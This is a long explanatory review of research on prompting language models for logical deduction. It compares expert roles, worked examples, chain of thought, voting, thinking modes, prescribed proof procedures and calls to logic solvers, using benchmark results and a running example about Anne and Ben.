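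The kind of test may explain some of the disagreement, because a role can evidently make an answer read better without making it more accurate. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), long expert roles improved open-ended answers in five of eight categories, including reasoning. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, every version of the expert role lowered accuracy, and the shortest lowered it the least.

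A role may also change how strict a model is. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), models rated the logic of online comments after direct, step-by-step and expert-style prompts. The ratings moved up or down with the prompt, but sound comments always scored higher than fallacious ones. A similar shift toward strictness on three-way questions would change some True answers to Unknown, raising accuracy where Unknown is correct and lowering it where True is correct, without improving the model's reasoning.

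Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, changed models' personalities without using the prompt. They identified neurons associated with traits such as extraversion, then boosted or suppressed them while the model ran. In four models with seven to nine billion parameters, all ten personalities raised scores on a test of following instructions, by 11 to 15 points on average, but lowered scores on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. Low extraversion lowered BBH scores by 39.5 points.

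Across five sizes of Qwen2.5, the effects on reasoning and arithmetic peaked at seven billion parameters and shrank almost to noise at 14 billion, but the effects on following instructions persisted. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models reason in a way that personality disturbs less, though the evidence comes from one family, with only one model at the largest size. Oddly, opposite personalities had the same effect. High and low extraversion both hurt reasoning, so some of the damage may come from altering neurons directly, which is a much stronger intervention than a sentence in a system message.

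### Telling a model not to reason

Since a line praising the model's logic does so little, a line forbidding logic should be a useful check. In *DivLogicEval*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025) added this sentence to their prompt for GPT-3.5: "Please try your best to answer correctly without performing any logical reasoning". They used three multiple-choice tests with four options per question. ReClor takes its questions from the LSAT and GMAT admission exams, and LogiQA 2.0 takes them from Chinese civil service exams. Their own test, DivLogicEval, joins unrelated sentences into counterintuitive arguments.

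| Test | Original prompt | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| ReClor | 57.3% | 59.8% |
| LogiQA 2.0 | 51.9% | 53.2% |
| DivLogicEval | 32.2% | 28.6% |

GPT-3.5 did slightly better on ReClor and LogiQA 2.0, two well-known tests of logical reasoning, when the prompt forbade logical reasoning. Chung and colleagues report no significance test, and gains of one or two points on tests of 1,000 to 1,500 questions could be chance. They also used a stricter score, which counts a question as right only if the model answers it correctly in all four rotated orders of the options. On that score, ReClor rose from 32.1% to 35.0% and LogiQA 2.0 rose from 15.9% to 20.7%, a gain that is harder to attribute to chance.

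This doesn't show that GPT-3.5 answers without reasoning. A model can't necessarily stop processing text in a certain way when told to, and Chung and colleagues think the instruction only reduced its use of logic. The instruction also tells the model to try its best, which might have helped by itself. The paper doesn't report whether the model wrote fewer steps, so it's unclear what the instruction changed.

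The result is more informative about the tests. If accuracy on ReClor doesn't fall when a model tries to avoid logic, a good score there is weak evidence of deduction, because general knowledge and a feel for plausible answers may be enough. The fall on DivLogicEval fits this explanation, since its questions lack those cues. But GPT-3.5 started only 7 points above guessing there, so it showed little logical ability even before the fall.

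### A system message with some content

A system message is a reasonable place for rules that apply to every question. In the fuller prompt for Anne and Ben, those rules are everything except the context and the query, which stay in the user's message. *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (2026) describes an automatic method that produced similar rules. GPT-4.1 used a list of common errors to write a FOLIO prompt for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. The first error on the list is confusing False with Uncertain, and the prompt explains the difference at length.

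Anyone who wants to add "You are a careful logician" to a prompt can test it by running the same questions with the rules alone and with the rules plus the role. Ku's experiment lacked that comparison. If the two prompts lead to different results on 5% of the questions, reliably detecting a 2-point difference takes about a thousand questions. The scores for True, False and Unknown should be kept separate, because the role may only make the model answer Unknown more often.

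## Worked examples, step-by-step instructions and thinking effort

Role lines hardly change how a model works through a question. Other additions give the model solved examples to copy, or make it write more before it answers. The simplest is the line "Give your reasoning", which the fuller prompt for Anne and Ben already includes. How much these additions help depends on the model, and most of the evidence for them comes from models that didn't yet reason at length by themselves.

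### The techniques and what they cost

A zero-shot prompt that asks only for the label uses the fewest tokens, since it takes one request and one word of output. The model has to work out the answer from the context without writing down any intermediate steps.

A few-shot prompt might include three solved queries about Carla and Dan, with the answers True, False and Unknown. Examples can clarify what instructions leave vague, including the answer format and whether unstated facts count as false. They also make the prompt longer, and the model may copy their accidental features. For example, if most of the answers are True, it may output True too often.

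A prompt can ask for a chain of thought in two ways. Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote the steps out in the solved examples. Kojima and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, used no examples and added the sentence "Let's think step by step". Steps can help because the model builds on its own text. Once it has written "Ben is not patient", it can use that sentence as a premise instead of making two inferences at once. Ku cites theoretical work showing that writing out steps lets a network with a fixed number of layers solve problems it otherwise couldn't. The output is then perhaps fifty or a hundred words long instead of one.

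Self-consistency runs the same chain-of-thought prompt several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and takes the most common answer. Running five chains takes five times as much computation as running one. Voting makes the model's most common answer even more common, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose the correct answer for "Anne is a teacher" is Unknown, and 60% of a model's chains end in Unknown and 40% in True. If the chains are independent, a vote of five gives Unknown 68% of the time. If only 40% of the chains end in Unknown and 60% in True, the vote is right 32% of the time, compared with 40% for a single chain.

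In tree of thought, the model proposes several possible next steps, chooses the most promising, and continues from there. If the statement to be judged is "Ben is kind", the candidates might be that Ben is not patient, that Anne is patient, and that teachers are not loud. All three follow from the context, but only the first helps to judge the statement. In the version that Chen and colleagues tested on JustLogic, each step takes one request to generate three candidates and another to choose one. The model may take up to two more steps than there are inferences in the proof, so a question with seven inferences can need 18 requests.

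### Two chains for "Anne is a teacher"

A chain that reaches the right answer might read:

> Anne is kind, and all kind people are patient, so Anne is patient. Every teacher is patient, but the context does not say that every patient person is a teacher, so this does not make Anne one. To show that she is not a teacher, I would need something that is true of all teachers and false of Anne. Teachers are patient and therefore not loud, but so is Anne. She may or may not be a teacher, so the answer is Unknown.

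One that goes wrong might read:

> Anne is kind, and all kind people are patient, so Anne is patient. Every teacher is patient. Since Anne is patient, she is a teacher. True.

Both chains begin with the same valid step. The second then affirms the consequent, which makes True the natural answer. Writing out the steps can therefore help a model detect a mistake, but it can also give the model a false statement to build on.

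The correct chain of reasoning for Unknown is much longer because it has to rule out both True and False. "Let's think step by step" doesn't specify how much checking is enough for Unknown. A solved example can show how much, which is a good reason to include at least one with that answer.

### Four older models on JustLogic

Chen and colleagues compared the techniques on the four models from 2024 described earlier. The percentages of correct answers were:

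| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Chain of thought | Vote of five chains | Tree of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 49.8 | 41.8 | 57.8 | 54.6 | 38.6 |
| Llama3-70B | 53.1 | 57.8 | 64.6 | 58.6 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.0 | 54.7 | 51.8 | 50.3 | 48.6 |
| GPT-4o | 53.8 | 58.3 | 65.6 | 67.1 | 71.4 |

The few-shot prompts contain three examples, because three worked better than six or nine. The chain-of-thought prompts also contain three, so the few-shot scores are a better baseline than the zero-shot scores, which would mix the effect of the examples with that of the reasoning steps. The steps added 16 points to the few-shot score for Llama3-8B and about 7 each for Llama3-70B and GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini lost 3 points, which could be chance, because the test has 1,050 questions and each score is uncertain by about three points either way.

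It isn't obvious why GPT-4o-mini gained nothing. With the chain-of-thought prompt it answered Uncertain to 68% of the questions, although Uncertain was the correct answer to only 35%. Perhaps it often stopped searching before it found the proof, in which case longer chains wouldn't help unless they also made it continue the search.

Tree of thought did best with GPT-4o and worst with Llama3-8B, which scored 38.6%, only about five points above guessing. Chen and colleagues report that most of the models made things up from one request to the next and failed to break the problem into coherent steps. The models also tended to conclude too early, so the prompt had to tell them to keep exploring. Tree of thought asks a model to judge its own candidate steps, so a model that can't tell valid steps from invalid ones will gain little from having three to choose from.

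Voting lowered the score for three of the four models, most clearly for Llama3-70B, by 6 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that voting may need many more than five chains. But more chains would help only on questions where the right answer is already the most common one. If a model tends to answer Uncertain when its reasoning goes wrong, a larger vote will produce Uncertain more reliably.

Chain of thought can partly replace a bigger model, since Llama3-8B with chain of thought scored higher than Llama3-70B without it. Using a newer model makes a larger difference than any of these techniques, but it costs more. GPT-5.5 scored 88.8% and cost about $0.26 per question, or roughly $270 for the whole test, while Llama3-8B cost $0.0003 per question, or roughly $0.32 in total.

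### When asking for steps lowers the score

The clearest case of harm from a step-by-step instruction is in the experiment by Tang and colleagues in 2023. They gave ChatGPT questions from ProofWriter's open-world version and removed all those whose answer was Unknown. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Proof depth | Zero-shot | "Let's think step by step" | Examples with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
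| 1 | 69.0 | 51.5 | 62.5 |
| 2 | 63.5 | 45.8 | 56.7 |
| 3 | 60.3 | 40.3 | not reported |
| 5 | 51.4 | 30.9 | not reported |

ChatGPT did worse with steps at every depth, and Tang and colleagues noticed that it answered "Cannot be determined" more often. That was never the correct answer. Based on its score at depth 5, if ChatGPT was right at least half the time when it answered True or False, it must have given neither answer on at least 38% of the questions.

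Tang and colleagues think that working step by step may magnify the distraction from odd content, such as "The squirrel needs the dog". The loss was smaller when they replaced the names with symbols, which supports this explanation. But the score at depth 1 still fell by 13 points, from 69.1 to 56.2%, so the odd content can't be the whole explanation. A request for steps may also lead a model to look for an explicit proof and, if it doesn't find one, to say that none exists.

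If the Unknown questions had been left in, the same caution would have earned ChatGPT some points, so the experiment doesn't show that steps would have lowered its score on a normal three-way test. But steps can change how often a model answers True or False instead of Unknown, which could look like better or worse reasoning depending on how many questions have Unknown as the correct answer.

GPT-4, a stronger model, mostly benefited from step-by-step instructions and worked examples. On Tang and colleagues' family tree with ordinary words, it scored 79.2% zero-shot, 86.2% with the step-by-step instruction, and 91.1% with worked examples. When symbols replaced the words, the scores were 68.8%, 71.1% and 67.6%. The worked examples raised its score only when GPT-4 could also rely on what it knew about families. The small differences on the symbol version are more relevant to someone who wants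 to improve deduction in particular.

### Worked examples and syllogisms

More recent models may not need examples. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. The models had to answer "correct" if the conclusion follows from the premises and "incorrect" if it doesn't. The study is mainly about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is plausible, but it also compares prompts.

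Average accuracy was 82.7% with no examples and 79.1% with four. The examples were well chosen, with two valid and two invalid syllogisms, including one with a tempting conclusion. Over 6,720 paired answers, the models got 786 right only without the examples and 546 right only with them, a net loss of 240. The examples evidently changed which syllogisms the models solved.

The drop itself is less certain. It was just significant by one test after correction (p = 0.0495) and just not significant by another (p = 0.058), and a test of all four prompting strategies together found no effect. These tests also counted each model three times, once at each of three temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of words is). Temperature barely affected accuracy, so the three cases are nearly repeats, and the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. It is fair to conclude that four examples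 didn't help these models on average, and may have hurt some of them.

Poddar and colleagues also tried adding "Think through step by step", and found no difference from the plain zero-shot prompt. The models got 389 answers right only without the sentence and 374 only with it. But the prompt still required an answer of exactly one word, so a model that doesn't think before replying couldn't write out the steps without breaking that instruction. The result is therefore better evidence about contradictory instructions than about chain of thought.

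*Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (Manik and Wang, 2026) has the same problem, because some of its chain-of-thought prompts allow only the answer. The paper compares zero-shot prompts with chain-of-thought prompts, with and without examples, on seven open models, using questions about science, mathematics and common misconceptions. No prompt was best in every case. The largest Gemma 4 model tested had the top overall score, 77.6%, with a zero-shot prompt, while a smaller Gemma 4 model reached 75.8% with worked examples. Changing the prompt changed the models' ranking, so a comparison that uses only one prompt may favor some models by accident.

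### Voting with reasoning models

Ku tested voting on the LSAT with the eight reasoning models described earlier. Each model answered 1,037 questions five times. The vote was between 0.4 and 1.7 points more accurate than the first answer for the six larger models, and 3.9 and 4.9 points more accurate for the two small distilled models, which were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

Ku's explanation is that the larger models repeat their mistakes. All five answers agreed on 89 to 95% of the questions, and Ku writes that a wrong answer was typically the same all five times. That doesn't quite fit GPT-5's results. Its first answers were wrong on about 28 questions, and the vote corrected 18 of them without making any right answer wrong. But GPT-5 made only about 12 mistakes in the separate run with no system message, so the first answers in the voting run may just have been unusually poor. Voting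 did almost no better than that separate run, though it used five answers per question instead of one.

Scoring five chains for quality and picking the best can work better than counting their answers. Ku trained DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B on 209 questions with official explanations to do this scoring. On a newer test of 77 questions, the model got 40 right with its first answer, 43 with a vote and 49 with the best-scoring of five chains. Presumably, some of the six extra correct answers came from sound chains that had been outvoted by chains sharing a mistake, which is the main weakness of voting. The difference is small, though, and Ku calls the experiment a pilot.

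### Models that think before they answer

In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague and colleagues (2024) concluded that chain-of-thought prompts help mainly with mathematics and logic. A reasoning model writes out steps whether or not the prompt says "Let's think step by step", so an experimenter who wants to compare answers with and without written reasoning has to switch the thinking off.

Ku did this with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, the only two of the eight models that allowed it. On the 77-question test, Claude Opus 4 fell from 98.7 to 90.9% and GPT-5 from 98.7 to 93.5%. These falls of 8 and 5 points amount to six and four questions. On the larger set they were only 2.5 and 3.4 points, but much more certain:

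| Model | Type of question | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Logical reasoning | 99.1% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5 | Reading comprehension | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Logical reasoning | 97.9% | 94.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Reading comprehension | 97.8% | 97.5% |

For Claude Opus 4, nearly all of the benefit of thinking was in logical reasoning. For GPT-5, the two types of question differed by only about one point. When scores are this high, a gain of a few points can remove most of the mistakes. GPT-5 made about 47 mistakes with thinking off and about 12 with it on. Thinking rarely turned a right answer into a wrong one. This happened on three questions for GPT-5 and seven for Claude Opus 4.

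The experiment may understate the value of written reasoning. The scores with thinking on match those for the plain prompt, which didn't limit the reply to a letter. If the runs with thinking off used the same prompt, the models could still reason in the visible answer. Turning thinking off and requiring a letter-only answer would test how well they do without written steps.

Thinking doesn't guarantee good reasoning either. The two distilled models write long chains of reasoning in the style of DeepSeek-R1 and still scored below 64%. In Poddar and colleagues' study, the "Thinking" version of Qwen3-Next 80B scored 72.7%, compared with 79.4% for the ordinary "Instruct" version. The Thinking version accepted only 43% of the valid syllogisms. Poddar and colleagues counted tied votes as "incorrect", so they may have done the same with chains that ended without a readable answer, though the paper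 doesn't discuss this.

### Long chains that never finish

In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) studied when written reasoning hurts and found that the main problem was chains that don't finish. They built a set of over 23 million statements in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", each with a formal proof that it is true or false. They trained two versions of the same models, one to write the proof and then the answer, and the other to give the answer directly. Both versions were trained on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested on statements with longer proofs.

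Tong and colleagues describe each kind of statement by its depth, the number of steps in the proof, and its breadth, the number of different statements of a given size. Broad and shallow kinds are like a boule, a round loaf, and narrow and deep ones are like a baguette. There were four kinds:

- all statements of propositional logic
- statements built only with "if ... then"
- statements that only require checking whether one proposition appears in a list joined by "or"
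- versions of the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must contain at least two pigeons

The models that wrote proofs usually did better on the first two kinds of statements, which are broad, especially the larger models. The models that answered directly did better on the membership and pigeonhole statements. The gap reached 50 percentage points for a seven-billion-parameter model on the pigeonhole statements, whose proofs can be exponentially long.

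Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a summary from November, explains that long chains dilute the information a model needs for the answer. The explanation comes from a much simpler task, in which a one-layer network learns several separate chains of symbols and has to say whether one symbol leads to another. The network either answers directly or first lists every symbol in the relevant chain. Doubling the network's width doubles the length of chain it can learn when it answers directly, but increases that length by only about 41% (a factor of √2) when it writes the list first. The one symbol that matters is harder to pick out of a longer list.

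When a network answers directly, its accuracy on longer distances falls with the square of the number of separate chains. Accuracy stays level when the network writes out its steps first, because it does the same check for every pair and what it learns carries over to new pairs. The network that answers directly overfits the pairs it saw in training.

The paper is more cautious than the summary about whether this explains the results on logic. Many of the models' proofs for the deep statements never ended. Tong and colleagues found that the models that wrote proofs were generally less likely to call a true statement false or the reverse. So an evaluation should record unfinished chains separately from wrong conclusions, because some of those chains might reach the right conclusion with a higher output limit.

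The models that scored high with direct answers may not have deduced those answers. A person can often judge a pigeonhole statement by counting pigeons and holes, and a model might learn a similar shortcut without following the formal proof. Tong and colleagues scored only the final answer in this comparison. When they checked the proofs separately, they found correct answers with invalid proofs, so a correct answer doesn't show valid deduction even when the model wrote a proof.

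The models in the experiment learned to copy proofs from a fixed search procedure, including its dead ends, whereas reasoning models such as GPT-5 learned by reinforcement learning and can find shorter routes. The proofs about Anne and Ben are also only one or two steps deep. The results therefore don't show that a reasoning model should think less about Anne and Ben. They are more relevant to questions that need dozens of steps, where a long chain is more likely to go wrong or run out of space.

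### What OpenAI recommends

OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* advises against asking o-series models, such as o3 and o4-mini, to "think step by step" or "explain your reasoning". These models already reason internally, and the guide warns that the instruction can make them perform worse. It also recommends trying a prompt without examples first. If examples are needed, they should match the instructions closely. For example, a solved example that answers False because a fact is missing would contradict the open-world definitions in the Anne and Ben prompt.

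The advice changes when thinking is off. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* recommends encouraging the model to think or to outline its steps if the effort setting is "none", which is the default for GPT-5.4. A user who keeps the default and asks for a one-word answer will therefore get one with no written reasoning behind it. According to the same guide, higher effort isn't always better, and the right level depends on the task.

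For GPT-5.5, OpenAI suggests describing the desired outcome and leaving out step-by-step guidance unless the exact path matters. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* gives no advice on whether to ask for steps. Two of the models it covers, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, have no setting that turns thinking off, so there is rarely a need to decide whether to ask them for steps. GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna do have that setting.

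OpenAI doesn't publish experiments with this advice, but the advice agrees with most of the evidence above. Writing out steps helped several older models that wouldn't otherwise have done so, and thinking helped GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. None of these experiments shows that asking for steps helps when thinking is already on. In the Anne and Ben prompt, "Give your reasoning" is worth keeping if thinking is off, but it is probably unnecessary for accuracy if thinking is on.

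The line can also be worth keeping because, according to Ku, users of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro see only a summary of the model's thinking. Anyone who wants to check the inferences has to ask for a proof in the answer itself, and that proof may differ from the reasoning the model used to find the answer.

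## Prescribing a proof procedure or using a solver

The prompt "Let's think step by step" leaves the steps up to the model. A prompt can instead specify a procedure for finding a proof, or it can ask the model only to translate the question into logic so that a separate program can find the proof. Both ideas come from automated theorem proving, the branch of computer science that builds programs to search for proofs.

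### Forward and backward chaining

Forward chaining starts from the facts. It applies every rule whose condition matches a known fact, adds the conclusion to the facts, and repeats until a full pass through the rules adds nothing new. In the example, Anne is kind, so she is patient, and since she is patient, she is not loud. No rule adds anything more, so the procedure stops.

Backward chaining starts from the query and looks for a rule whose conclusion is the query or its negation. For "Anne is loud", that rule is "No patient person is loud", so the search next checks whether Anne is patient. Two rules could show that she is. If the search tries "Every teacher is patient" first, it fails to show that Anne is a teacher and goes back to try the other rule. That rule only requires her to be kind, which the context states. So Anne is patient and therefore not loud, and the answer is False.

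When the query is about Anne, backward chaining doesn't process the facts about Ben, while forward chaining derives everything it can, including conclusions irrelevant to the query. This difference hardly matters with five sentences, but it can matter a lot with hundreds of rules.

Both procedures would answer Unknown to "Ben is kind". The correct answer is False, but proving it takes modus tollens, which neither procedure uses. Working forwards derives nothing new about Ben, because no rule has being loud as its condition. Working backwards stops at once, because no rule concludes that anybody is kind or not kind.

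The simplest fix is to add the contrapositive of each rule, such as "No loud person is patient" for "No patient person is loud". Forward chaining can then start from the fact that Ben is loud and reach the answer False. This is enough for Anne and Ben, but not for every context. Suppose a context says that Carla is either kind or a teacher, and that all kind people and all teachers are patient. Carla must be patient, but proving it requires reasoning by cases, because the context doesn't say which she is and so forward chaining can't apply either rule.

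### Programs that call the model for each step

Early versions of this idea did not leave the whole procedure to the model. *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) alternated two prompts. In the first, the model selected the sentences needed for the next step, such as "Anne is kind" and "All kind people are patient". In the second, it saw only those sentences and stated what followed from them. The conclusion was added to the context and the cycle repeated.

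Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *LAMBADA*, used backward chaining. A program kept track of the goals and called the model for four small tasks. For "Anne is loud", these would be:

- **Fact checking:** the context neither states nor denies that Anne is loud.
- **Rule selection:** "No patient person is loud" bears on the query.
- **Goal decomposition:** to use this rule, find out whether Anne is patient.
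- **Sign agreement:** the rule concludes "not loud" and the query says "loud", so if Anne is patient, the answer is False.

According to McGinness and Baumgartner (2024) in *Steamroller Problems*, Kazemi and colleagues reported a significant improvement over both chain of thought and Selection-Inference. The method takes many requests to answer one question, but the program, rather than the model, records which goals are still open and which attempts have failed.

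### The whole procedure in one prompt

McGinness and Baumgartner wanted to know whether a model could carry out such a procedure by itself if the prompt explained it. *Steamroller Problems* tested three models from December 2023. They added three from 2024 in McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls*, and three reasoning models from 2025 in McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*

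Each model answered up to 300 PrOntoQA questions per prompt, split equally among proof depths of one, two and three. The statements were contrary to fact and included distractors. The only answers were True and False, and a reply that the matter couldn't be determined counted as False, so the experiments provide no evidence about Unknown as an answer.

The bottom-up prompt, which teaches forward chaining, gives these instructions:

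1. Treat a statement about a named individual ("Sam is a cat") as a fact, and a statement linking two classes ("Cats are birds") as a rule.
2. List the rules, and then list the facts as the current facts.
3. Take each rule in turn and see whether its condition fits a current fact. A rule about cats covers Sam even though it doesn't name him. If it fits, use modus ponens and add the conclusion ("Sam is a bird") to the current facts.
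4. See whether the current facts include the query or its negation, and if so, answer.
5. Otherwise go through all the rules again until there is an answer, which may take three or four rounds.

The prompt doesn't tell the model what to do when a round adds nothing, since on PrOntoQA there is always an answer to find. With "Anne is a teacher" a model that obeyed it to the letter would never stop. It also teaches no modus tollens. A version for three-way questions might read:

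> List the facts about named people, then the rules. After each rule, write its contrapositive. For example, after "all A are B", write "whoever is not B is not A". Go through all the rules and add every new fact that follows. Repeat until a complete pass adds nothing. Answer True if the facts include the query, False if they include its negation, and Unknown otherwise.

This gets all four queries about Anne and Ben right. It would still miss Carla's patience, and McGinness and Baumgartner didn't test anything like it.

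The top-down prompt teaches backward chaining, but its example contains a mistake called denying the antecedent. Given the question "Does Sam not swim?" and the rule "Birds swim", it tells the model to ask whether Sam is not a bird, although Sam might swim without being a bird. A model that reasons this way could also conclude from "Teachers are patient" that somebody who isn't a teacher isn't patient.

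The third procedure, the magic set transformation, works backwards from the query to find the relevant rules and then chains forwards using only those. For "Anne is patient", it would drop the rule about loudness.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The number in brackets is the percentage of those correct answers in which the required steps came in the prescribed order. The "one example" prompt shows a solved question with its steps but doesn't explain a procedure.

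| Model | One example | Bottom-up | Top-down | Magic set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66 | 69 (56) | 56 (45) | 64 (71) |
| Gemini Pro | 74 | 72 (59) | 56 (48) | 77 (68) |
| GPT-4 | 94 | 95 (94) | 99 (46) | 94 (96) |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 95 (100) | 95 (72) | 94 (94) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85 | 97 (96) | 95 (79) | 94 (93) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 92 | 98 (97) | 93 (68) | 91 (87) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92 | 97 (100) | 97 (97) | not reported |
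| o3 | 100 | 100 (100) | not reported | not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 100 (99) | 100 (99) | 99 (100) |

The bottom-up prompt helped Claude 3 Opus most, raising its score by 12 points over the single example, and raised Llama 3.1's by 6. It made little difference to the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but increased GPT-4's average output from 92 tokens to 311. The two 56% scores for the top-down prompt are no better than guessing.

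Models already tend to reason from facts to conclusions, and McGinness and Baumgartner don't report how often models do so when the prompt prescribes no order. A high figure for bottom-up order may therefore have little to do with the instructions. The top-down order is a better test of whether models follow the instructions, and the six older models kept to it in only 45 to 79% of their correct answers. McGinness and Baumgartner think backward chaining is hard because a model has to backtrack and remember which paths it has tried. GPT-4 had its best score with the top-down prompt while mostly not following it, so faithful execution of the procedure doesn't explain that score.

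Two of the papers disagree about how often Claude 3 Opus followed the bottom-up order. In *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls*, McGinness and Baumgartner report that it rarely did, because it wrote the rules before the facts. The later paper gives 96%. The prompt printed in the later paper asks for the rules first, so the model seems to have been following the prompt. The 96% is more believable because they read 835 responses themselves for the later paper, whereas the earlier check relied on language-processing software.

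The "stall" in the title refers to the finding that no 2024 model did significantly better than GPT-4 when the prompt gave a solved example or a procedure. The stall had ended by June 2025, when o3 scored 100% both with one example and with the bottom-up prompt. o3 also scored 97% with no instructions, so a procedure could raise its score on these short proofs by at most three percentage points.

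### Two calls to a solver

Alternatively, the model can write the context and the query as formulas and let a solver work out what follows. P stands for the five first-order formulas given earlier for Anne and Ben, taken together. They include ∀x (patient(x) → ¬loud(x)) for "No patient person is loud".

A solver such as Z3, made by Microsoft, looks for a situation in which a set of formulas is true. If there is one, the set is satisfiable. Deciding a query Q takes two calls, one for P together with Q and one for P together with ¬Q:

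| Query Q | P with Q | P with ¬Q | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| patient(Anne) | satisfiable | unsatisfiable | True |
| loud(Anne) | unsatisfiable | satisfiable | False |
| teacher(Anne) | satisfiable | satisfiable | Unknown |
| kind(Ben) | unsatisfiable | satisfiable | False |

If P can't be true together with ¬Q, then Q holds in every situation where P does, which is the definition of True. Z3 can therefore get "Ben is kind" right without being given modus tollens as a rule. For "Anne is a teacher", Z3 can also return the two situations it found, one in which she is a teacher and one in which she isn't, as evidence that the answer is Unknown.

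If both calls come back unsatisfiable, the formulas contradict each other, usually because of a bad translation. Z3 may also fail to settle a call and return "unknown", which a program would be wrong to report as the answer Unknown.

The solver must also match the test's convention. Prolog, a programming language built on backward chaining, applies rules only from condition to conclusion, so a Prolog version of the example can't derive that Ben is not kind. That suits ProofWriter, whose labels don't use modus tollens, but it would be wrong for a prompt that uses the classical definitions.

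### How a mistranslation becomes Unknown

Suppose the model translates "No patient person is loud" as

> ∀x (patient(x) → quiet(x))

This is reasonable English, but "quiet" and "loud" are now unrelated symbols, and no formula rules out Ben being both. Both calls for "Ben is kind" come back satisfiable, so the answer changes from False to Unknown, as does the answer for "Anne is loud". The solver gives no error message because it processed the formulas it received correctly.

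On a True or False test, a program can detect this. When McGinness and Baumgartner paired small models with Z3, they ran both calls and asked the model to repair its translation if the results were the same. The check is much weaker with three possible answers, because a correct Unknown also produces two satisfiable results.

A better translation prompt can prevent some of these errors. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models*, have the model declare every predicate with its meaning in English, use only those predicates, and write the original sentence beside each formula. A reader can then quickly see that the list contains both "loud" and "quiet". Even so, duplicate predicates were the main source of error in their solver runs on the standard tests. According to *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026), translation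 quality still limits many solver systems.

### Logic-LM, LINC and the choice of solver

Two systems from 2023 made this approach popular. In *Logic-LM*, Pan and colleagues had a model translate the problem and used the solver's error messages to correct the translation. In *LINC*, Olausson and colleagues translated each problem several times, ran a theorem prover on each version, and took a majority vote. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, Logic-LM scored about 12 percentage points higher than chain of thought on ProofWriter, and LINC scored about 26 points higher, both with GPT-4. An unknown part of those gains comes from the corrections and votes.

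The systems also used different solvers, which makes them hard to compare. Lam, Thatikonda and Shareghi (2024), in *A Closer Look at Tool-based Logical Reasoning with LLMs*, tested three solvers with the same four models, the same questions and one solved example in each prompt. A translation that didn't run counted as wrong. These are the percentages of correct answers on ProofWriter's open-world version:

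| Model | Z3 | Prover9 | Pyke |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.2 | 95.7 | 79.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.9 | 87.0 | 53.3 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 91.0 | 62.5 | 36.7 |
| Command R+ | 87.0 | 56.7 | 51.5 |

The choice of solver changed Gemini 1.0 Pro's score by 54 points. Lam and colleagues report that the share of translations that ran at all varied by nearly 50%. No solver was best for every model. Prover9, whose input looks much like textbook logic, suited the GPT models, while Z3, whose input looks like Python code, suited the other two.

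Brackets and spelling accounted for much of this. Across all the tests, about a quarter of GPT-4o's translations for Z3 failed to run, but fewer than 1% ran and gave a wrong answer. With Pyke, nearly all ran and 14% gave a wrong answer. The Z3 failures lowered scores more than Pyke's wrong answers did, but they are less dangerous because the user can see them and try again.

FOLIO, which has human-written sentences, was much harder. GPT-4o with Prover9 produced formulas that ran for 84% of the questions and got 66.5% of all questions right, so about one in five of the answers it returned was wrong. In one case, GPT-4o split "Eastern wild turkey" into two properties, being eastern and being a wild turkey. In another, GPT-3.5 Turbo translated "Marvin cannot be from Earth and from Mars" as "not both". Lam and colleagues count this as an error because the question needs "exactly one of the two",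 though the sentence literally means "not both". Adding examples to the prompt didn't reliably help. GPT-4o with Prover9 scored 66.5% with one example, 58% with two and 62% with four.

### Solver or chain of thought

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models and gave each method one attempt, without votes or corrections. The chain-of-thought prompt had no examples and the translation prompt had three. If a translation didn't run, the program guessed. On the 600 ProofWriter questions in their test, the percentages of correct answers were:

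| Model | Chain of thought | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.4 | 98.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.4 | 98.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.9 | 98.6 |
| GPT-5 | 98.6 | 98.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.2 | 95.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80.5 | 88.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 98.8 | 45.0 |

The large gains of 2023 have disappeared. With worked examples in the chain-of-thought prompt, GPT-5 scored 99.6%, higher than its score with the solver. Oddly, four different models all scored 98.6% or 98.7% with a solver. The method may be failing on the same eight or so questions each time, or some of those questions may be mislabelled.

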